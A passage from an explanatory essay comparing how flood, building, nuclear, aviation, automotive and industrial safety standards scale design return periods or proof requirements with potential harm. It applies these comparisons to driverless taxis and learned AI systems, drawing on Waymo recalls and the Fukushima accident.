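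This result covers only how vehicles move, which is a small part of what a driverless taxi encounters. A good fit to the recorded data also can't establish that the curve continues far beyond that data. Tyre grip limits how hard a vehicle can brake or steer, so a power law might hold for unusual manoeuvres but not for the most extreme ones, where that limit applies.

Many difficult situations on the road have no measurable size, so it is more useful to ask how many kinds exist and how often each occurs. Koopman (2018), an engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, compares two imaginary worlds in which a test car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. One world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, and the other has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles.

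After a billion miles of testing in the world with 100 kinds of surprise, the developers have seen each kind about ten times and, with luck, have fixed them all. In the world with 100,000 kinds, they have seen about 1% of them. Even if they fix all of those, the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. To make surprises ten times rarer, they would need about 230 billion miles of testing, compared with 230 million in the world with 100 kinds. Both figures assume that the developers fix each kind perfectly after seeing it once.

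The same concern appears in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), which argues that a heavy tail of surprises could defeat any simple process of driving until something fails and then fixing it. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in his slides, though. His later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, treats the definition of such a rare case as open to discussion. One of his examples is a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflections of red lights.

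Developers could learn something about the tail by counting how often surprises repeat. A thousand surprises in Koopman's world of 100 kinds would be mostly repeats, while in the world of 100,000 kinds nearly all of them would be new. But the count depends on which surprises the developers treat as the same kind. If the child in the raincoat counts as a pedestrian, the car has met thousands of similar cases, but if the reflections confuse the software, the car may never have met one. The right grouping depends on how the software behaves, which is hard to predict for learned software. This is the main reason nobody can yet say with confidence which tail an AI system faces.

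### From one car to a fleet

The return period of a dangerous condition depends on how many vehicles are exposed to it. If one car meets the condition once in 100 years, its owner may never see it. Waymo had 4,488 driverless vehicles by late November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A fleet that size would meet the condition about 45 times a year, or once every eight days. For the whole fleet to meet it only once in 100 years, each car would have to meet it only once in 448,800 years.

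The shape of the tail determines how much wider the range must become to achieve this. With South Holland's exponential tail, surviving a condition 4,488 times rarer would require a dike about 2.8 m higher. With a power law whose a is 2, it would multiply the required level by 67. In *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Squair (2018) draws on Koopman to argue similarly that if surprises have a heavy tail, the very rare ones will start to appear when a company puts many more vehicles on the road.

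It is debatable whether the tolerable rate should apply to each car or to the fleet. A passenger's risk on one trip doesn't increase because the company buys more taxis. If the taxis replace human drivers who crash more often, a larger fleet could reduce road deaths. Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its vehicles have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A limit per mile therefore makes sense for separate accidents. Where a shared fault could make many cars fail together, a limit for the whole fleet is also needed, because a rate per mile doesn't show whether crashes happen one at a time or all at once.

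Waymo's recall over closed freeway lanes illustrates the terms of the formula. Rivers reports that Waymo's vehicles were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November. Spread over 4,488 vehicles, that is about one incident per car every 45 years, or somewhat more often if only part of the fleet used freeways. Across the whole fleet, it is about 100 incidents a year, which is an estimate of L for this one condition.

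None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury, so c might be low, but 11 cases are too few to be sure. If one in five such incidents led to a collision, 11 incidents without one would still happen about 9% of the time, and the fleet could then expect 20 collisions a year. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips throughout the United States while it worked on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The three incidents in one day also suggest that incidents don't occur independently, although a simple average would imply that they do. For example, a single badly marked building site can affect every taxi that passes it.

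### Where the calculation becomes unreliable

The best return period for the South Holland dike is 125,000 years, but van Dantzig had no reliable tide data from before 1888. He therefore had to extend a line fitted to about 65 years of records by a factor of roughly 1,900, and he admitted that there were no grounds to assume the line would hold in the long run. The highest recorded floods tended to be higher than the line predicted, perhaps because a different type of storm had caused them, but friction ought to make extreme heights rarer than the line predicts. He tried two other standard curves, and neither fitted better.

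The best height is more sensitive to errors in the tail than to errors in the damage. If B were 10% larger, the best height for South Holland would rise by about 35 cm, as it would if the damage were almost three times the estimate. Because of such doubts, Van Dantzig chose the least favourable values he considered realistic. For Central Holland this gave 6.73 m, which he thought rather pessimistic, and he regarded about 6.00 m as reasonable. He also conceded that anyone who picks the "best" values for such poorly known constants is already making part of the political decision.

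The interest rate is one of these constants. In an example from Eijgenraam, raising it from 4% to 7% raises the optimal flood probability from 1 in 3,500 to 1 in 2,000 per year. Van Dantzig found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on the interest rate at an arbitrary moment. The cost of widening the range of conditions an AI system can handle is even more uncertain. An engineer can price another metre of dike, but a developer usually can't say in advance what it will cost to make a car safe in one more kind of situation. Without a figure for I, a regulator can't calculate a tolerable rate from costs and has to set one directly.

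Conditions also change after the calculation. Van Dantzig expected the dikes to sink by about 0.7 m per century relative to the sea. With B at 0.33 m, that would make floods about eight times more frequent after a hundred years. The sea rose more slowly than he feared, about 22 cm per century, while the economy grew faster than he assumed. According to Eijgenraam, the two errors happened to nearly cancel out. A software company can change the conditions its cars face far more abruptly, by opening a service in another city or sending them onto faster roads. The old records then describe different conditions, and a return period based on those records may be wrong from the first day.

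The hardest cases are conditions that can't be ranked on one scale. Floods can be ranked by the height of the water, and some road hazards can be ranked in a similar way. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its vehicles because on faster roads they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they couldn't cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. Engineers could rank such lanes by water depth. But nobody can say whether a closed lane is more extreme than a police officer's hand signal, or how far the range must stretch to include both. Without a ranking, "at least as severe" has no meaning, and neither does the return period of a single design level.

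Engineers can sometimes construct a single scale for different conditions. Fog, rain and speed all affect whether a car can stop within the distance it can see, so the spare stopping distance can serve as a common measure. Where engineers can't construct a scale, they have to list the kinds of condition and add up how often each one occurs. The formula still applies, but L is now the combined frequency of all the uncovered kinds. If L may be no more than once in 10,000 years and there are 1,000 such kinds, each can occur only once in 10 million years on average. Kinds that nobody has thought of also count toward L, and in Koopman's example of 100,000 surprises, they would still make up 99% of the total after a billion miles.

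## How building, flood and nuclear rules widen the range as harm grows

Engineers who write rules for buildings, dikes and nuclear sites can't measure gales and floods on one scale either. They usually set a separate return period for each kind of condition and lengthen it as the severity class rises. For higher classes, they also add kinds of conditions that designers can ignore in lower ones.

### Stronger winds for more important buildings

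New York's wind table uses the same return periods as ASCE 7-22, the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard for the loads that US buildings must withstand. According to its appendix, *Wind Hazard Maps for Long Return Periods*, the design winds for Risk Categories I to IV have return periods of 300, 700, 1,700 and 3,000 years. McAllister, Wang and Ellingwood (2018), in *Determining Mean Recurrence Intervals for Updated Wind Maps in ASCE 7-16*, recommended these periods for the previous edition. They calculated how rare the design wind had to be to meet the reliability targets already in the standard.

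The table shows the resulting gust speeds for New York, as given by American Legal Publishing. The last column follows from these speeds, because wind pressure grows with the square of speed.

| Risk Category | Example | Return period | Design gust | Chance of a stronger gust in 50 years | Pressure compared with Category I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Garden shed | 300 years | 110 mph | 15% | 1.00 |
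| II | Most buildings | 700 years | 117 mph | 7% | 1.13 |
| III | Large school | 1,700 years | 127 mph | 3% | 1.33 |
| IV | Hospital with emergency surgery | 3,000 years | 132 mph | 1.6% | 1.44 |

A return period ten times longer raises the gust speed by 20% and the pressure by 44%. The four speeds closely fit an exponential tail, in which each tenfold increase in return period adds about 22 mph. Wind in New York therefore follows much the same pattern as the sea at South Holland, and widening the range requires relatively little extra strength.

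The speeds are uncertain, though. Outside hurricane areas, ASCE puts the standard error at 7 to 9 mph for a 700-year gust, 9 to 11 mph for a 3,000-year gust and 13 to 16 mph for a 100,000-year gust. It expects similar errors on the hurricane coast for return periods beyond about 1,000 years. If New York's true 3,000-year gust were 10 mph higher than the table shows, the hospital's 132 mph gust would have a return period of about 1,050 years. The hospital would then have less protection than the code is meant to give a large school.

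Climate change could have a similar effect. Hintermaier and Lin, in *An Investigation of Climate Change Effects on Design Wind Speeds*, simulated hurricanes along the US Gulf and Atlantic coasts under a high-emissions scenario. In up to 26% of the counties they studied, and up to 54% of the coastal ones, a Category III building designed from current maps would have the lifetime protection of Category I or less. The emissions scenario is deliberately pessimistic, but under it a building's protection can drop two classes while its design and use stay the same.

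Flood rules for the same buildings use shorter return periods. Under a 2023 supplement to the standard, buildings in Category II and above must withstand at least a 500-year flood, while barns and sheds need only withstand a 100-year flood (ASCE, 2023). Slides from the Natural Hazards Center give 750 years for Category III and 1,000 years for Category IV. Published flood maps typically omit these two levels, so designers multiply the 100-year level by a scaling factor, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Major Changes to ASCE 7-22 Flood Loads*. For a 1,000-year flood, the factor is 1.5 on rivers and 1.25 on the Great Lakes. The same tenfold increase in return period therefore widens the range twice as much on rivers as on the Great Lakes.

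A hospital must therefore withstand a 3,000-year wind but only a 1,000-year flood. If wind and flood were independent, one or the other would exceed its design level about once in 750 years. Designing for a 30,000-year wind would lengthen that interval to only about 970 years, because nearly all the remaining cases would be floods.

### When greater harm adds a kind of condition

ASCE 7-22 was the first edition to include tornado loads, and they apply only to Categories III and IV. Kneifel, Levitan and colleagues (2022), in *Economic Analysis of ASCE 7-22 Tornado Load Requirements*, explain that Categories I and II are exempt because of their return periods, which are 300 and 700 years. Because a strong tornado rarely hits any particular building, the tornado speed at those return periods is generally so low that ordinary wind puts more load on the building. At the 1,700 and 3,000 years used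 for Categories III and IV, tornado loads can be greater, so designers in the tornado-prone part of the country have to check for both.

A tornado loads a building differently from a gale. The air pressure changes as it passes, updraughts in its core lift the roof, and its wind is faster near the ground than higher up, the reverse of ordinary wind. Designers can therefore skip tornado loads only where the tornado speed is below 50% or 60% of the ordinary design wind speed, depending on the terrain. A building that can withstand a 130 mph gale may still be too weak in places for a 90 mph tornado.

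Kneifel and colleagues found that designing for tornadoes as well would usually add little cost. They priced 36 combinations of two school designs, nine cities and two kinds of terrain. The added cost exceeded 0.07% of the project budget in only six. In many of the others, ordinary wind still determined the design load, or normal construction was already strong enough.

The design speed also depends on the building's size, since a tornado is more likely to hit a large building. Similarly, a fleet of taxis meets a rare condition more often than a single car does.

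However, the risk categories rate one building at a time. A house is in a low category because few people would die if it alone collapsed, but a tornado can destroy thousands of houses at once. The 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, killed 161 people and damaged or destroyed about 8,000 buildings. The new tornado loads apply only to Categories III and IV, which make up about 1.7% of buildings in the tornado-prone region, so they will protect schools and hospitals but very few homes.

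Making a driverless taxi safe in heavier rain, a more extreme condition, doesn't help it understand a police officer's hand signal, an additional kind of condition. Building engineers have a short, slowly changing list of natural hazards and can check which ones matter at each return period. A taxi company has no comparable list, so it can't be sure that lengthening the return period will add every kind of condition it should.

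### From radiation dose to return period

The U.S. Department of Energy's standard NE-STD-1020-2025, *Natural Phenomena Hazards Analysis and Design Criteria for DOE Facilities* (2025), sets out every step in getting from potential harm to a return period. It covers earthquakes, wind, floods, lightning, rain and snow, and volcanic eruptions. Designers apply it to individual structures and pieces of equipment, so a wall and a pump in the same building can belong to different categories.

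Analysts first estimate the unmitigated consequences of a failure, including the radiation dose to a member of the public. At a privately funded facility, an item belongs in category 1 if that dose would be below 5 rem, category 2 if it would be from 5 to 25 rem, and category 3 if it would be above 25 rem. Government-owned facilities use the same public thresholds for categories 2 and 3, and add separate thresholds for nearby workers. Chemical releases have their own limits.

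Categories 4 and 5 have no fixed threshold. Designers must consider them if the public dose would be at least ten times the 25 rem threshold, or if a large population would receive more than 25 rem. The second test matters because a dose limit for one person is the same whether an accident affects a farmhouse or a city.

The category then determines a performance goal and a return period. For earthquakes, the goal is the yearly frequency with which an item may suffer more damage than its safety function allows. *DOE-STD-1020-2016, Natural Phenomena Hazards Analysis and Design Criteria for DOE Facilities* (Jasim-Hanif, 2017) illustrates the two ends of the scale with a commercial building, in category 1, and the containment around a reactor, in category 5. The preceding version of the standard uses the same scale.

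The return periods for floods and wind are as follows.

| Category | Flood, for items that water would disable | Flood, for other items | Straight-line wind | Tornado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 years | 100 years | Building code, Risk Category II | Building code |
| 2 | 2,000 years | 200 years | Building code, Risk Category IV | Building code |
| 3 | 10,000 years | 2,500 years | 2,500 years | 50,000 years |
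| 4 | 25,000 years | 6,250 years | 6,250 years | 125,000 years |
| 5 | Separate guidance | Separate guidance | Separate guidance | Separate guidance |

The two flood columns differ because structures have some spare strength, while the department assumes that equipment vulnerable to water always fails when submerged. In the formula L × c + W ≤ T, c is therefore 1 for a flooded pump and lower for a wall. In categories 3 and 4, the wall's return period is a quarter of the pump's. If both had the same tolerable rate and no other faults, that would be consistent with a one-in-four chance that a flood above the design level breaks the wall.

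The return period is only part of the protection, as the wind column shows. Category 2 follows the building code for hospitals, which means a 3,000-year wind. Category 3 items are more dangerous but have to withstand only a 2,500-year wind. However, they must also meet stricter nuclear codes for concrete and steel and, where tornadoes matter, withstand a 50,000-year tornado.

Between categories 3 and 4, the return periods grow more slowly than the harm. Designers must consider category 4 at ten times the dose threshold for category 3, but every return period is only 2.5 times longer. In the rule T = K / S^m, that would correspond to an m of about 0.4, whereas van Dantzig's cost calculation gives an m of 1. The comparison is rough, because a tenfold dose isn't necessarily ten times as harmful and the performance goals also change.

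Cost and precedent also affect the figures. The tornado periods are 20 times longer than those for straight-line wind, partly because commercial nuclear plants already used very long periods for tornadoes. The department says the longer periods also protect against uncertainty "without placing undue hardship or cost on the design".

As in the building code, a higher category can add new kinds of condition. Designers can ignore a source of flooding if its return period is longer than that of the design flood. If an upstream dam would burst and flood the site once in 5,000 years, designers would have to consider it for a category 3 pump but not for a category 2 pump. Similarly, a nuclear facility at the department's Hanford site in Washington State needs a volcanic hazard assessment, but an office there doesn't.

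Designers need to add up the frequencies of flood sources before they exclude any of them. If they applied the rule about flood sources to each source separately, ten independent sources that could each flood the site once in 11,000 years would all be outside the design basis for a category 3 pump. Together, those sources would flood the site about once in 1,100 years.

Designers must also collect more evidence as the potential harm grows. For a coastal site with a history of tsunamis, they need records of past tsunamis. If the site has equipment in category 4 or 5, they also need data on ancient floods, which geologists can date from physical traces. These data address the difficulty van Dantzig had with his 65 years of tide records, although some floods leave no traces.

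An item that holds no dangerous material can still need protection because of its position. If a light metal platform could fall on a safety pump in an earthquake, designers have to include the platform in their analysis. The standard's term for this is a system interaction, and it would be easy to miss if each part were rated alone.

### What has to work afterwards

These return periods apply to the safe range. A site doesn't have to operate normally during a 10,000-year flood, but its safety equipment must still work. US power reactors follow the same principle with their operating basis earthquake and the larger safe shutdown earthquake. The plant must stay safe in the larger earthquake, but the owner doesn't have to pay to keep it generating electricity throughout.

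The Department of Energy makes a further distinction between how rare an earthquake an item must survive and how much damage it may suffer. The permitted damage has four levels:

- A: almost collapsing, but still stable
- B: moderate permanent deformation
- C: limited permanent deformation
- D: almost no permanent deformation

Jasim-Hanif notes that the damage level is independent of the category. An item must survive an earthquake whose size depends on the potential harm, and its safety function determines how much damage is acceptable. A wall that only has to avoid falling on a pump can be at level A, even if the pump is in a high category. A room that must keep radioactive dust inside usually needs level C or D, because small cracks could let the dust out.

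This makes it more affordable to keep a system safe across a wide range of conditions. A driverless taxi that hits a deep pothole could similarly be allowed to damage a wheel and make its passengers late, as long as it stops without hurting anyone. If its maker required an undamaged car and an uninterrupted ride in every rare condition, much of the budget would be spent on convenience.

### Dams and the largest possible flood

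US engineers design the most dangerous dams for the probable maximum flood instead of a flood with a set return period. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *EP 1165-2-1* describes the probable maximum flood as the largest flood reasonably possible. The Corps uses it to set the height of a dam and the capacity of its outlets and spillway where a failure would be intolerable.

The probable maximum flood is also the upper limit for any dam's design flood. Once a dam is designed for that flood, further growth in the potential harm doesn't widen the range. A dam in the highest class has the same design flood whether it is above a town of 10,000 or a city of a million. That is reasonable if the river can't produce a larger flood. But engineers have to estimate the limit from a severe combination of weather and ground conditions, and the Dutch committee of 1940 concluded that floods at sea had no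 practical limit.

Water Power Magazine's *Classification of dams in terms of incremental consequences of dam failure* combines the two approaches in a table. The table grades dams by an index of the danger to people that a dam's failure would add to the danger from the flood itself. For an index below 1, it suggests a design flood with a return period of less than 1,000 years. Between 1 and 100, the suggested period rises from 1,000 to 100,000 years, and above 100 the design flood is the 100,000-year flood or the probable maximum flood. The return period thus becomes a hundred times longer when the danger is a hundred times greater, a proportional rule that the nuclear categories don't follow. The table is a suggestion in the trade press, so it doesn't show what regulators require.

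A dam's rating can also become too low if people build houses in the valley below it. Engineers call this hazard creep, and the Association of State Dam Safety Officials gives it as one reason to update emergency plans regularly. The dam's design flood stays the same unless somebody reassesses it. This is similar to the case where staff start using the hospital booking assistant for medical decisions, except that the change happens outside the dam owner's property.

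### Dikes that fail below the design level

Until 2017, Dutch standards specified how rare a water level each dike had to withstand. According to TU Delft, the return period was 10,000 years in South Holland, 1,250 years for river dikes elsewhere and 250 years for most dikes along the Meuse. Only the standards for the west of the country came from a calculation of costs and damage. *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* (den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok, 2025) describes how the authorities extended them to other areas by judging the type of flooding and its consequences.

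Engineers had expected the dikes to fail less often than the water rose above its design level. But a national risk analysis then estimated that areas protected by 1-in-1,250-year river dikes often had about a 1-in-100 chance of flooding each year. The main reason was soil failure. Water can seep under a dike and wash out sand, or soak the slope until it slides, while the river is still below the top of the dike.

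The formula shows that a higher dike would help little. Water levels above the design level occur 0.0008 times a year (1/1,250), but the estimated failure rate is about 0.01. Even if every such water level caused a flood, failures within the design range would account for at least 0.0092 a year, or 92% of the total. If the authorities raised the dike until the river never reached the top but did nothing about the soil, the dike would still fail about once every 109 years. The failure rate is a rough result from a risk model, but the estimate would have to be several times the true rate before raising the dike became the main remedy.

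Since 2017 the standards have limited the yearly chance that a section of dike fails, which includes failures of the soil. However, den Heijer and colleagues note that the economic calculations behind the new limits consider only waves washing over the dike. The cost of raising the dike is based on a standard shape that is assumed to prevent soil failure. If a dike needs additional work on the soil, raising it safely costs more, and the economically best failure probability is higher than calculated. Limits on risk to individuals and groups also influenced the final standards.

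Dikes must also handle waves, which can wash over them before the average water level reaches the top. Den Heijer and colleagues estimate that at exposed places, the extra height needed for a given reduction in flooding may be up to about four times the height calculated from water levels alone. With South Holland's figures, making floods ten times rarer would then take up to about 3 metres of extra height instead of 0.76 metres.

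Den Heijer and colleagues warn that the new standards may lead authorities to drop measures that only reduce flood damage, or never consider them. For example, a dike with a clay core breaks more slowly than one with a sand core and lets less water through, which reduces the damage. But this doesn't help the authorities meet the standard, because it doesn't lower the chance of failure. A regulator who specifies only how wide a system's safe range must be could have the same effect, by giving the system's maker no credit for making failures less harmful.

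### What the tsunami did at Fukushima

The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan considered tsunamis but underestimated their height. After 2002 the expected height was 5.7 m. In March 2011 the tsunami went over a 10 m seawall, according to Hirose (2024). The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* calls the resulting accident the worst at a nuclear power plant since Chernobyl.

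The plant's operator, TEPCO, had seen higher estimates before the accident. The IAEA found, in a passage of its report quoted by International Business Times, that TEPCO took no interim measures in response and that the Japanese regulator didn't require it to act promptly. The agency also criticised a long-held assumption in Japan that the plants' technical design was robust enough. A longer return period in the rules would have helped only if someone had recalculated the wave and then changed the plant.

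The accident also involved a combination of conditions. Hirose shows that the earthquake cut the outside power supply and the tsunami then left only one emergency diesel generator working, at Unit 6. The generators were there to replace the outside supply, but they were poor protection against this event because the earthquake that cut the power also caused the tsunami that flooded the plant.

An invented example shows how much such a link can matter. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, and all its generators fail in 1 in 10,000 of those cases. If that were the only danger, the plant would lose all power once in 100,000 years. Now suppose that once in 1,000 years an earthquake both cuts the outside power and sends a wave over the generators. The plant then loses all power about once in 990 years, roughly a hundred times as often. More reliable generators would hardly change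 this figure unless they could also survive the wave.

Protection against stronger shaking wouldn't have kept the water out either. A long return period for earthquakes covers the shaking, but designers have to deal separately with the tsunami, the loss of power and their combination. The Department of Energy's standard for its own sites lists combinations for floods. With a peak river flood, for example, designers must consider waves from at least a two-year wind, and ice or debris. For a tsunami the list adds only the tide, although according to a note some sites may need other combinations. Designers therefore have to think of pairing the tsunami with a power cut from the same earthquake themselves.

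## How aviation, car and industrial rules demand stronger proof instead

Aviation rules require the more dangerous equipment on an airliner to fail less often, and they require its maker to check it more strictly. They don't require it to handle a wider range of conditions, because all the equipment flies through the same weather, whether it steers the aircraft or lights the cabin. Rules for cars and industrial machinery mostly take the same approach.

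### One range for the whole aircraft

Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rewrote in 2024, covers the equipment on airliners and other large aeroplanes. The current text, in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires equipment that matters for safety to perform as intended under the aeroplane's operating and environmental conditions. Under the accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), these conditions include the full normal operating envelope in the flight manual, any changes to that envelope in an emergency, and weather the aeroplane can reasonably be expected to meet. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a matching rule, and the FAA says most of the remaining differences are in wording or structure.

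Severity affects this range in only one way. Equipment whose failure would reduce safety must work throughout it, while a seat-back screen may stop working anywhere, as long as it doesn't start a fire or disturb other systems. Above that threshold, severity changes the permitted failure rate instead. The FAA gives these limits:

| Class of failure | Effect on passengers | Highest probability per flight hour |
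|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

A crash that kills two people and one that kills 400 are in the same class, so the limit stops falling once the harm reaches the top class. EASA also plans to apply the one-in-a-billion figure to small electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

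The figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they wanted fewer than one system-related accident per 10 million hours. Because adding up every possible cause was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one per billion flight hours.

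The total therefore depends on the number of ways to fail. If 1,000 aircraft of one type fly 60,000 hours each, a single failure condition at the limit has about a 6% chance of occurring. A hundred such conditions would cause six crashes on average. If a learned system had 10,000 ways to fail catastrophically, each at the limit, it would cause an average of one crash every 100,000 hours. Nobody knows how to count the ways a neural network can fail, so a limit on each of them wouldn't control the total.

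The FAA warns against relying on the number alone. A design that meets it in calculations still doesn't comply if experience indicates that the failure can happen. A single fault must also never cause a catastrophic failure, and faults that engineers can't show to be independent count as one. By the same reasoning, three copies of one neural network are poor backups for each other, because an image that causes an error in one will probably cause it in all three.

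The 2024 rule also covers latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. Suppose a backup system is broken half the time without anyone knowing, and the main system fails once in 500 million hours. The two together would meet the one-in-a-billion limit, but the aircraft would often be flying without a backup. If two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the rule limits the combined probability of the hidden failures to 1 in 1,000. A driverless taxi's emergency stop could also fail unnoticed, since it may go unused for months.

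Severity also determines how much checking the maker has to do. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible. Makers can instead control the development process so that they find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. This process needs more rigour where a malfunction would be more serious. A review of the design and installation is usually enough for a minor failure, but a catastrophic one normally needs a detailed safety analysis.

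A condition's rarity does little to help makers meet the safety limit. Engineers who design an aeroplane to land in very poor visibility should usually assign such visibility a probability of 1. They also can't average a brief danger over a long flight. If a system needed only for landing fails on one flight in 100 million, averaging over a ten-hour flight would give a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. Under the guidance, engineers instead divide the probability per flight by one hour, which gives one in 100 million per hour, ten times the limit.

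The guidance allows exceptions. It lists accepted probabilities for some conditions, and engineers don't have to combine a single fault with an environmental condition that is extremely remote. The second exception is a cut-off for rare conditions, like the return periods in a building code.

### How car makers discount rare situations

Car makers use ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, to rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, the chance of being in a situation where the failure is dangerous, runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). Controllability runs from C0 to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* notes that controllability refers to control by the driver,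 not the car's electronics.

The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, the strictest. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the shortcut of adding up the three numbers. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. An event with a lower total, or a zero on any scale, gets no ASIL.

Suppose an electronic fault turns a car's wheels sharply at motorway speed. People could die (S3), cars often drive at that speed (E4), and the driver has no time to react (C3). The total is 10, so the maker must meet ASIL D. Now suppose a fault in a towing mode locks the steering while another vehicle pulls the car along a main road. People could die too, and the driver has just as little chance to prevent it, but few cars ever need a tow (E1). The total is 7, so the maker only has to meet ASIL A.

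The less strict level applies only if the fault is dangerous solely in the rare situation. If the same fault could also lock the steering in normal driving, the maker would have to meet the stricter level.

The level changes how engineers build and check the system. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives an example from the standard's software rules. At ASIL C, the only highly recommended way to handle errors is to let the system degrade gracefully. At ASIL D, the software also needs an independent parallel system.

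Controllability can't lower the ASIL of a driverless taxi. If a fault makes a car drift gently out of its lane on a motorway, an attentive driver can usually correct it, so the fault is rated C1 for controllability. Combined with S3 and E4, that rating requires ASIL B. In a driverless taxi, C1 becomes C3 and the same fault requires ASIL D.

The exposure rating is also doubtful for automated cars. Carmakers can look up exposure in standard tables, such as those of the German car industry association, but *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a research review, points out that estimates based on human driving may not fit vehicles that drive differently. For example, an automated taxi that stops in the road whenever its confidence is low will meet fast traffic from behind more often than a human driver does.

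### When nothing is broken

ISO 26262 deals with faults, but a car can also cause a crash when every part works as designed. The standard, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), excludes a system's nominal performance from its scope. A study published by the US regulator NHTSA, which applied the standard to a lane-centring system, therefore left out perception failures and poor lighting where no electronics had malfunctioned. Those may be the main dangers for a car that steers by camera.

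A second standard, ISO 21448, covers this gap under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) applies an earlier version to a hypothetical motorway driving system. The method sorts driving scenarios by whether the car is safe in them and whether its developers know about them. If the developers know that low sun hides the lane markings from the camera, that scenario is known and unsafe. They can then improve the camera or the software, or restrict when the system operates.

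The hardest scenarios are unsafe ones that developers don't know about. Developers have to search for them, for example by driving long distances on public roads or randomly varying conditions in a simulator. Once they find one, they can treat it like any other known danger. Because the search can never be complete, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* proposes that they keep searching until the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

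Developers therefore need a target for the remaining risk. Becker and colleagues discuss comparisons with crash statistics and human behaviour, as well as probabilistic calculations. Those calculations require an estimate of how often each triggering condition occurs. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) reports that PEGASUS, a German research project, tried to produce such estimates. The paper also mentions a simulation study that included two triggering conditions but ignored how likely they were.

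A more harmful system should have a lower target, so its developers have to search longer. The search is a form of proof, but it also uncovers conditions that nobody had thought of and that the car must then handle. In SOTIF, stronger proof therefore also tends to widen the safe range.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) gives guidance on building convincing safety arguments for AI in road vehicles. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 tailors and extends the other two standards for AI components. For a network that detects pedestrians, the maker has to consider the training data as well as the code. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't prescribe a wider range of conditions for systems that could do more harm.

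### Factories and medical simulations

Industrial control has a more general standard, IEC 61508, with four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a protective function that operates only occasionally, SIL 1 allows between one failure in 10 and one in 100 times the function is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows between one failure in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank gets too high once in five years, and a relief system has to open a valve. If the operator tolerates one burst in 10,000 years, the relief system may fail at most once in 2,000 uses, which requires SIL 3. If the same tank stood beside a town and a burst would do ten times the harm, the limit would be one failure in 20,000 uses, or SIL 4. The pressure the system has to handle is the same in both places. Here too, the requirement is looser when the dangerous condition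 is rarer. If the pressure got too high only once in 500 years, the relief system at the first site could fail once in 20 uses, so SIL 1 would be enough.

Electronic Design calls these levels one-dimensional because they express only a probability of failure. The operator accounts for severity earlier, when choosing the tolerable rate. *Risk Management Core* (2023) contrasts this with ISO 26262, which merges the required risk reduction and the integrity of the safety function into one rating. The paper separates them again for automated driving because the technology is new, which makes it easier to see whether a low rating comes from mild harm or from a rare situation.

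It is hard to show that a neural network meets any SIL. ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. They also started work on a more formal specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still a draft in 2025.

Engineers use computer simulations to support decisions about medical devices. ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, bases the amount of validation a simulation needs on how much the decision depends on it compared with other evidence (model influence) and how much harm a wrong decision could do (decision consequence). Suppose a simulation predicts whether the frame of an artificial heart valve will crack. If the maker also bends real frames millions of times in a laboratory, the simulation has less influence and needs much less validation than if it replaced those tests.

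The US Food and Drug Administration adopted this approach in its 2023 guidance on simulations for medical devices. In 2025 it proposed a similar one for AI models that produce evidence about drugs. Both start from a defined context of use. A higher risk can require tests over more of the conditions within that context, but it doesn't extend the context itself. For example, a maker might validate a low-risk simulation at one typical blood pressure, but a high-risk one at the extremes as well.

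Model influence is a useful measure for AI systems that give advice, but it can be hard to estimate. A hospital may describe its diagnostic software as a second opinion even though its doctors rarely disagree with it. The software then has far more influence than the description suggests, and the maker should validate it for that level of influence.

### Two ways to meet the same limit

Building codes and car standards look very different, but both try to keep serious harm rarer as it gets worse. For each kind of condition, the limit is

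f × q ≤ T

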